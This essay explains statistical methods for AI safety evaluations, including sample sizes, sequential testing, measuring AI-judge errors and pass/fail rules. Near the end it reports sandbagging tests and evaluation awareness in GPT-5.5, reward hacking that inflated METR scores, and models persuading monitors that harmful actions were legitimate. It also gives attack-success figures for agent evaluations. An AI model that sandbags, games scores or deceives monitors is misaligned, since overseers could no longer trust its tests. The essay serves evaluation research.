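A developer who halved its model's failure rate and checked with AdvBench would fail to detect the improvement more than three-quarters of the time. For the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in a single model takes only 299 prompts with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. The failure rates here are assumptions. The suites also measure different things (XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and should be answered), so the table is a better guide to sample sizes than to the suites' quality.

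By the same method, if the old assistant fails 0.5 per cent of the time and the new one 0.25 per cent, the fraud company would need about 7,400 independent prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Low power also means that finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two systems are equally safe. A system card that reports "no significant change" from the previous model should state how large a change the test could have detected.

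Testers can gain statistical power with less work than writing thousands of prompts. They can give both systems the same prompts and analyse the difference on each one, so that prompts that are easy or hard for both systems add less noise. They can also collect more answers per prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which this reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent. Neither method removes clustering. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the comparison between one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between them came mostly from a few subjects.

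### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Before choosing any of these methods, testers have to decide whether to measure performance on the prompts they ran or on the larger set those prompts represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, is based on this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all the questions similar to those in the test.

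Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. If the questions are fixed, only the model's answers vary, and enough repetitions will remove nearly all of the uncertainty this causes. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the test designers happened to choose, and repeating those questions can't remove that source of uncertainty. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

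Many evaluators calculate the standard error of the average score by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy. The fraud company's claim covers attempts by outsiders, who won't confine themselves to its 600 prompts, so it needs an interval for generalized accuracy.

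The report's other contribution is to show evaluators how to use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers question q correctly follows

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b_q,

where a is the model's general ability and b_q is how easy the question is. The analyst assumes that the b_q values follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. Because the model uses this assumption to pool information across questions, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did when Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. If the assumption is badly wrong, the narrower interval is misleading, though the fitted model offers some ways of checking.

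Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on both. On the tables, they answered each question more consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, more of the variation came from answering the same question differently each time. In a safety test, this distinction would help a developer decide whether to fix particular prompts or look for a general source of unreliability.

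*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied such models to safety benchmarks, with a separate term for each prompt because it had run every prompt under several conditions. The fraud company can't do the same with its main result, which had no failures. The best-fitting failure rate is then zero, and the fit gives no usable interval unless the analyst adds outside assumptions. The exact bound and the beta-binomial model, with its assumed ρ, are better suited to a run with no failures.

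### Looking at results before the test ends

Every calculation so far assumes that the testers fixed the number of trials in advance and analysed the results once. In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when they like them. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the significance threshold. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), checking the results five times without adjustment raised a nominal 5 per cent error rate to 16.5 per cent. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models, checked 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal 5 per cent error rate produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30 to 51 per cent of runs.

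Checking results before the trials finish is harmless if it can't lead to an early pass. Suppose the fraud company will pass its assistant only if all 598 trials are clean. Its testers can check every answer as it comes in, because a failure at trial 200 only tells them sooner that the assistant won't pass.

The problem arises when the team extends the test because of a failure. Suppose the 598 trials contain one failure, and the team runs 349 more because one failure in 947 would also be acceptable. An assistant that fails exactly 0.5 per cent of the time now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it again.

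Testers who want the option of stopping early can use group sequential testing, which *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) borrows from clinical trials. The evaluator decides beforehand how many times to check the results and applies a stricter standard at each check, so that the chance of error over the whole test stays at 5 per cent. On data from 206 models that handle images and text, the method cut the cost of evaluation by 80 per cent while keeping each score accurate to within 2.5 points. The paper's version relies on a normal approximation, which fits poorly when almost every outcome is the same, as in a test for rare failures.

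Khosravi and Huo use an approach that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop as soon as the money reaches $20.

For the fraud assistant, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 0.5 per cent or more, choosing the bets that would pay best if the true rate were 0.1 per cent. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.999/0.995, a gain of about 0.4 per cent. Each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, a loss of four fifths. A clean run reaches $20 after 747 trials, and a run with one failure takes 1,149. Being able to check the results at any time therefore requires about 150 extra clean trials, but the evaluation can now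 still succeed after a single failure.

Pilditch, of AISI, offers a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings it removed between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned trials with little change in the scores. When the measured rate falls below 1 per cent, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, to allow more time for rare events to appear. The tool's settings still need care. With the precision Pilditch used in these trials, an interval 5 percentage points wide, a test for rare failures could stop when the interval was 1 point wide, which is twice the fraud company's entire limit of half a point.

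### Testing many categories

A company that tests many kinds of harm has a similar problem. Suppose the fraud company divides fraud into 20 categories and tests each with 598 independent trials against a limit of 0.5 per cent. If the assistant is exactly at the limit in all 20, each category has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent.

The company needs to correct for testing 20 categories if it plans to switch on whichever ones pass. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. The permitted error for each category falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, so each needs 1,196 clean trials, twice as many as before. If the company will release the assistant only when all 20 categories pass, it needs no correction, because an assistant with even one category at or above the limit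 has at most a 5 per cent chance of being released.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is more awkward when testers are looking for harm, because it makes a real problem harder to report. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, compared ordinary answers with answers guided by a policy for such adaptation. Human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 guided answers and 1 in 72 ordinary ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time (p = 0.116). Holm's correction, which is less conservative than Bonferroni's, raised the p-value to 0.579. *PresenceBench* presents the difference as a hypothesis to investigate and does not claim that the guidance causes failures.

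*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used a more lenient method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This is a reasonable way to choose which categories to examine further. A difference like the one in *PresenceBench*, six failures against one, is worth following up but doesn't prove anything, so a developer should run a fresh test on that comparison alone, with enough prompts to settle it.

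## Measuring the judge's errors

The fraud company's clean result consists of 600 decisions by an AI judge. If the judge misses harmful answers, the assistant may have failed several times without anyone noticing. Like a medical test, a judge can make two kinds of error, so two rates describe its accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

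### How much depends on the judge

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change a safety score considerably. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score the same answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent across the versions, and rewording alone accounted for up to 20 points of such differences. GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points. The range also differed by type of harm, at 39.6 points for copyright and 3.5 for cybercrime. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was right.

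Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks and found that scoring methods with a strict, explicit rule for harm gave the steadiest results. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average rank correlation of 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). The agreement on fraud is mildly encouraging for the fraud company, although judges that agree can still be wrong.

Simple scoring rules also produce errors. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, rescored 258 recorded attacks on AI agents. The original rule counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. This rule gave a success rate of 21.7 per cent. When Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool, the rate fell to 1.2 per cent.

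### Labelling a sample

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check an AI judge against human decisions on a representative sample. The fraud company can do this in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the target's current outputs in each category of fraud, including outputs that the judge did not flag.
2. Have at least two people label each output under the written judging rule, without seeing the judge's decision or each other's.
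3. Measure how well the people agree, and settle their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance.
4. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate in each category, with intervals.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, requires labelling some unflagged outputs, though testers are tempted to skip them because most are dull refusals. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs. People label all 50 and find 40 harmful, then label a random 95 of the other 950 and find 1 harmful. Each output in that sample represents ten unflagged outputs, so the judge probably missed about 10 harmful ones, and its sensitivity is about 40/50, or 80 per cent. Counting the missed output only once would give 40/41, or 98 per cent. The 80 per cent estimate is still shaky, because it relies on a single missed output. The company can find more harmful answers by labelling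 outputs from the run with its filters off, provided those answers resemble the harmful ones that the finished product would give.

Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 outputs as harmful, and only 3 of these are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100, but two people who marked 5 outputs each at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

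kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A low kappa often means that the judging rule is unclear, in which case the company should rewrite the rule before attributing the disagreement to the judge.

In the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. Maple and colleagues then had one person label each of the remaining 819 responses, so nobody can measure disagreement on them.

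Error rates need to be measured separately for each category because some harms are harder to recognise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The fraud company's judge might therefore catch a threatening message but miss a polished investment scam. But categories with few examples give wide confidence intervals. If the judge catches 8 of 10 harmful answers in one category, the interval for its sensitivity there runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

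### Correcting the flagged rate

Let p be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, so

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

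Suppose a judge with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags 12 of 600 answers, or 2 per cent. The corrected failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3 per cent. That implies about 7.6 harmful answers, of which the judge caught about 6. The other 6 flags are probably false alarms. With so few flags, people should read all 12, which leaves only the harmful answers the judge missed to estimate.

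The corrected rate is uncertain because the testers estimated all three numbers in the formula. If the company measured the judge's errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the corrected rate. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 cuts the standard error to about 0.8 points. When failures are rare, most answers are harmless, so a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the corrected rate.

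*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how to include these uncertainties in an interval. The study used a judge to decide whether points from different reviews were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. Because pairs from the same paper are related, the researchers resampled whole papers. They then drew new values for the judge's error rates and applied the correction. They repeated these steps 10,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of results.

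A poor judge makes the correction unstable. If sensitivity is 30 per cent and the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the correction divides by the difference, 0.2, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the corrected rate by 5 points. No formula can correct for a judge whose two rates are nearly equal, because it flags harmless answers almost as often as harmful ones.

### What missed answers do to a clean run

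The fraud company's judge flagged nothing, so its only possible errors are harmful answers it missed. When the company tests the judge on 100 answers known to be harmful, the judge flags 80. The exact two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity is 71 to 87 per cent.

The testers' upper bound, 0.71 per cent after allowing for related prompts, applies only to the rate of *flagged* failures. If the judge catches as few as 71 per cent of harmful answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.71 per cent divided by 0.71, or about 1.0 per cent, which is twice the company's limit. (The matching digits are a coincidence.) Even if all 600 prompts were independent, the bound on the true rate would be 0.70 per cent, still above the limit.

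Combining the two bounds also lowers the confidence. The method that gave 0.71 per cent produces too low a bound at most 5 per cent of the time, and the lower end of the sensitivity interval is too high at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The combined bound can be wrong only if at least one of these is wrong, which happens at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Confidence in it is therefore at least 92.5 per cent. To restore this to 95 per cent, the company can calculate both bounds at 97.5 per cent confidence, which raises the first to 0.88 per cent and the combined bound to about 1.2 per cent.

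The company could make up for this judge's misses by running more prompts. At 92.5 per cent joint confidence, it would need about 845 independent prompts without a flag, compared with 598 for a perfect judge. Or it could have people read all 600 answers, which would take one person about 20 hours at two minutes each. Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone can be the better use of a labelling budget. They examined seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. A judge becomes more useful when there are too many answers for people to read.

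### A judge's stated confidence

Calibration also has a second meaning. Some judges attach a probability to each decision, such as "90 per cent likely to be harmful". Those probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are harmful, so about 90 per cent of the answers given that score should be harmful. This is different from having low error rates.

Testers need the judge's error rates at the cut-off they used, because calibration doesn't show how well a judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is harmful. A judge that gives every answer a 1 per cent chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell the answers apart. A second judge that gives every harmful answer 60 per cent and every harmless one 55 per cent is badly calibrated, yet it makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 58 per cent. Testers should choose the cut-off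 before the run, since raising it reduces false alarms but means more harmful answers are missed.

Shaw also tested an AI judge as a safeguard. It reviewed each action that an agent proposed and blocked those that did not fit the user's request. In 367 decisions, it blocked 6 per cent of legitimate actions and missed the only successful attack. Hardly any of the actions it flagged with high confidence were attacks. Shaw calls the analysis underpowered, and missing a single attack is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 95 per cent, so the false-alarm rate is the more reliable finding.

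### When error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the labelled sample. The MLCommons figures show that this assumption can fail badly. On the labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few harmful responses, which tends to raise false alarms. In the benchmark, the judge flagged 18.65 per cent of responses under attack. The correction would put the true share of harmful responses at (0.1865 − 0.379)/(0.836 − 0.379), or about −42 per cent, which is impossible.

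The labelled sample must therefore have differed from the benchmark's responses in ways that affected the judge. It came from only 15 prompts, and it may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe rates as precise. They consider the judge consistent enough to compare systems, but accept that its errors may vary between them.

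*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that a judge's accuracy varied with the model it was judging. The study compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge's accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests ranged from 45 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 58 per cent for a larger Gemma model. These figures probably understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals. This selection also means the study can't give a judge's true sensitivity. Adding judges may not help much, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

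A company should not reuse a judge's error rates measured on another model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to mark biology answers. The gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In this test, applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

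The same thing can happen when a company updates its own target model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that newer models give longer explanations, hedge more and comply in part, so a judge checked on blunt refusals may no longer be reliable. Owiredu-Ashley found that three judges agreed on every clear success for the attacker but often disagreed on whether a refusal was complete or softened with alternatives. If an update makes the fraud assistant's refusals chattier, more of its answers will be borderline cases like these.

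Two checks can detect these changes. Running the judge again on a fixed set of labelled answers shows whether the judge has changed, for instance because its provider updated it. This check can't show whether the target has changed, so the company also needs to label fresh outputs after each update that affects the assistant's style. If the judge then catches 30 of 50 harmful answers, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 45 to 74 per cent. That excludes the old estimate of 80 per cent, so the company should stop using it.

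### A model judging its own family

Companies often use one of their own models as the judge, and it may favour answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. For each family, they compared the support its answers received from its own judge with the support that family's answers received from the other three judges. Simply counting how often each judge chose its own family would have made the family with the best answers look the most biased. Each judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This may be partly because judges prefer text they find easy to predict.

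Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, including their own, and hiding the names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

In both studies, judges decided which answer was better, not whether an answer was harmful. There is less evidence on harm, but it is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own families. Owiredu-Ashley recorded every case in which a model judged itself, but 15 conversations were too few to measure a bias.

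The fraud company should prefer a judge from a different model family if it can find one that is equally accurate. If it can't, it can measure the judge's sensitivity on the assistant's own harmful answers, which will reflect any leniency towards them, whatever the cause.

### What to record about the judge

The report's judge field should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring and check the error rates:

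- Model and version: the exact judge and its settings, or the names and roles of human judges.
- Prompt: the full instructions, with any examples given to the judge.
- Rubric: the written rule for what counts as a failure, including borderline cases such as a refusal that still gives useful details.
- Cut-off: the score at which an answer counts as harmful, and how the testers combined the decisions of several judges.
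- Labelled sample: when and how the testers drew it, from which target digest, how many people labelled each answer, and how many harmful and harmless answers it contained in each category.
- Error rates: sensitivity and false-positive rate in each category, with the counts and intervals. Without them, a clean run can't support a pass.
- Disagreements: where people disagreed with one another or with the judge, and how the testers settled each case.
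- Unusable decisions: how many of the judge's replies the software could not read, and how the testers counted them. In Zhang's experiment these made up 4.6 per cent of the total. If the fraud company had counted that share of its 600 answers as safe, about 28 of them would have passed without a verdict.

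## Deciding between pass, fail and insufficient evidence

The fraud company has a limit of 0.5 per cent and a clean run with several known weaknesses. To turn these into a verdict it needs a rule, and it should write the rule into the plan along with the threshold:

- Pass if the upper bound on the failure rate is below the threshold and the test meets every validity check.
- Fail if the lower bound is above the threshold.
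- Otherwise, record insufficient evidence.

The lower bound is the lowest failure rate compatible with the results at 95 per cent confidence. The validity checks cover faults in a test, such as a weak attacker, that can make its score misleading.

### What the rule gives for 600 trials

Suppose the 600 trials are independent, and people have confirmed every failure and missed none.

| Failures | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
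|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.498% | Pass, if the checks are met |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.06% | 1.05% | Insufficient evidence |
| 6 | 1.0% | 0.44% | 2.0% | Insufficient evidence |
| 7 | 1.2% | 0.55% | 2.2% | Fail |
| 12 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% | Fail |

With two failures, the observed rate is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 1.05 per cent. That would mean about 1,050 harmful answers a year, more than twice what the managers agreed to tolerate. The result is therefore not a pass, although a product team would probably want to call it one. To pass with two failures, the company would have had to plan about 1,260 trials from the start.

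Six failures are harder to judge. The observed rate is twice the limit, but an assistant exactly at the limit would still produce six or more failures in about 8 per cent of runs, so the evidence falls just short of a fail. The company should fix those failures anyway. The repaired assistant is then a new target and needs testing with new prompts, because it will resist the six attacks it was repaired against.

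Related prompts widen the interval in both directions. If the correlation within families is 0.1, 600 prompts count as 316 independent ones under the rough method used earlier. Seven failures are then no longer enough for a fail, but twelve still are, with a lower bound of about 0.9 per cent.

False alarms can also make an assistant fail when it shouldn't. If an AI judge flags 12 answers and human reviewers confirm only 6, the verdict changes from fail to insufficient evidence. Bad answers that the judge misses can't cause this mistake, because they only make the true rate higher than the counted rate.

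### When one failure is enough

For the fraud company, one failure doesn't settle the matter. It could even have passed with one if it had planned 947 trials.

Kaur calculates the rate at which one failure and a clean run are equally informative, when testers want to distinguish an unacceptable rate from an acceptable one that is r times as large. With n trials, the unacceptable rate at that point is approximately

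ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 600 trials and r = 0.5, this comes to about 1 in 870. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean run if the harm is rarer than that, and weaker if it is more common. The company's limit of 1 in 200 is well above this rate, so a clean run is the stronger evidence there.

If the limit is much stricter than the run could confirm, a single failure is enough for a fail verdict. One failure in 600 independent trials puts the lower bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 11,700. A system with a limit of 1 in a million therefore fails, even though 600 clean trials would have been almost no evidence that it met the limit.

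One success can also refute a claim that a system can't do something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that completing a task proves the capability, while failing to complete it may only show that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. Kaur's arithmetic supports them. If testers would wrongly confirm a finding 1 time in 100, one reproduced success multiplies by 100 the odds that the system is capable. When the event is rare, a run in which it doesn't occur hardly changes those odds.

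The fraud company should add a rule for attacks that anyone can repeat. Suppose one prompt gets a fake bank email out of the assistant every time. It counts as 1 failure in 600, but if fraudsters share it until 1 in 100 of their attempts use it, it will produce 1,000 harmful answers a year. The rule could be that any attack that works in, say, 8 of 10 fresh attempts is a fail, whatever the total count.

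Before anyone fails a system on a single result, a second tester should repeat the attack on a target with the same digest, and a person should read the answer.

### Checks that block a pass

Three of the checks below, on coverage, the attacker and refusals, can block a pass but can't undermine a fail. For instance, if a weak attacker finds twelve failures, a strong one would presumably find at least as many, so the fail stands. The other six can do both, though evaluation awareness rarely undermines a fail. In a dangerous-capability test, a fail means the model appears to have crossed the capability threshold.

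| Check | No pass if | Could it also undermine a fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The released system differs from the tested one | Yes, the failures may belong to a version nobody uses |
| Coverage | Nobody tested an important part of the claim | No |
| Attacker | The simulated attacker was weaker than the one in the claim | No |
| Judge | Nobody measured its error rates on this target's answers | Yes, through false alarms |
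| Refusals | Refusals hid what the model can do, or stopped attacks from reaching it | No |
| Contamination | The model had seen the test items | Yes, a high capability score may be memory |
| Broken tasks | The items were unsolvable, ambiguous or wrongly scored | Yes, if the scoring gave undeserved credit |
| Reward hacking | The system earned a safe score through a shortcut | Yes, if shortcuts inflated a capability score |
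| Evaluation awareness | The model may have behaved better because it recognised a test | Rarely |

The system being evaluated can differ from its description for a long time before anyone notices. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and raised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings, though to no higher than "low". Any result that assumed complete filtering during those months overstated how well the deployed product was protected.

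Coverage can also run out as models improve. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore gives no precise estimates above that length, and it said its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A developer whose threshold was 30 hours could not use this suite to pass a model. The problem appears to persist. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

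Weak elicitation can make a model seem far less capable than it is. In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. Barnett and Thiergart report that when another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. OpenAI found a similar effect in a newer model, GPT-5.5, which did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of keeping the relevant information as a long session fills up.

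Testers need to count refusals in capability tests. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and fails the other 60, the testers don't know whether it could have done the 40. OpenAI wants reports to include the number of samples affected by refusals. The developer can then supply a version that doesn't refuse, and the testers can run those tasks again.

To limit contamination, OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. Contamination makes a model look more capable in capability tests and better behaved in safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The fraud company would have this problem if its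 engineers trained the assistant on the 600 prompts and the testers then reused them.

Broken tasks are common enough that OpenAI treats them as a standard risk. Some have missing files, unreliable tools or wrong answer keys, and some contain the answer in a hidden file. In a capability test, an unsolvable task can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers can catch many of these faults by having a person try to solve a sample of the tasks with the same files and tools as the model.

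As described earlier, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers disqualified successes that involved reward hacking. If a developer had set its threshold at 10 hours, the verdict would have depended on those disqualifications. The report would then need to give both figures and explain the reviewers' decisions, because a reader who disagreed with them could reach the opposite verdict.

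### When a model recognises the test

Apollo, a research group that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which a model might use to hide a dangerous skill. Apollo set up a test in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6 per cent on a third task.

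The score is about as good as possible, but Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52 per cent of the samples that the model suspected an alignment test. The share was zero in comparison samples without the incentive to underperform. The model may have answered honestly because it is honest or because it recognised an honesty test, and we can't tell which from the scores. I don't expect more questions of the same kind to settle this.

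Kaur's analysis explains why. If a model decides how to behave once it suspects a test, all its answers depend on that one decision, and a thousand answers contain little more information than the decision itself. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout. Then it has at least a 10 per cent chance of producing a clean run of any length, so a clean run can lower the odds that a model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, which isn't enough for a company that needs a hundredfold reduction.

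Testers can make a test harder to recognise by sending attacks from ordinary accounts, mixed with harmless requests. They can also compare the model's behaviour when it mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, though a model may suspect a test without saying so. OpenAI gives outside evaluators access to reasoning traces where they need them for this purpose, and METR and Apollo have used that access since GPT-5. Anthropic has full access to its own models, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

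There is no agreed threshold for how much test awareness should block a pass, so it is a matter of judgement. For a safeguard such as the fraud company's, awareness matters less if a filter outside the model stops the harmful answers, because the filter works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. For a claim about what a model will do of its own accord, I think awareness in half the samples is ample reason to withhold a pass.

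### The verdict on the fraud assistant

The verdict on the first run is insufficient evidence. Nobody found a failure, so the lower bound on the failure rate is zero and the verdict can't be a fail. It can't be a pass either, because the upper bound is about 1.2 per cent, more than twice the limit, after allowing for related prompts and for failures the judge may have missed.

Two validity checks would have blocked a pass even if the bound had been lower. Nobody tested voice or other languages, and the simulated attacker stopped after one message.

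A useful verdict also states what evidence would settle the question. With the same judge, the company needs a run with no flags on 845 unrelated prompts. Alternatively, it can use families of 10 prompts. If the correlation within families is 0.1, it needs 121 families with no flags, because under the beta-binomial model ten such prompts provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones. (Under the rough method they provide only about as much as five, and the company would need 161 families.) Either run would have to use the attacker described in the claim, and the company would have to test the missing areas or narrow the claim to English text.

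### How developers have acted on missing evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. The company's policy at the time required it to act as though a capability was present if it could not rule that capability out. It therefore released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and described this as a precaution.

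Anthropic has since replaced that policy. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version relies on regular risk reports, and the ASL-3 protections should continue across the company's models. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, charged that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Flexibility is valuable when thresholds are guesses, but the old default had the advantage of applying safeguards without anyone having to win an argument for them first.

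An evaluator can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument drew on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

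METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to a Japanese news account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

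Part of the problem was the benchmark of covert capabilities that Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade internal monitoring. The reviewers considered it a poor substitute for testing evasion directly. It missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later used in real incidents. The reviewers recommended attacking the monitoring system end to end, which could provide enough evidence for a pass or a fail.

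METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects disaster. By the rule used here, METR supported the claim that risk was low, but there was insufficient evidence that the models were below the threshold.

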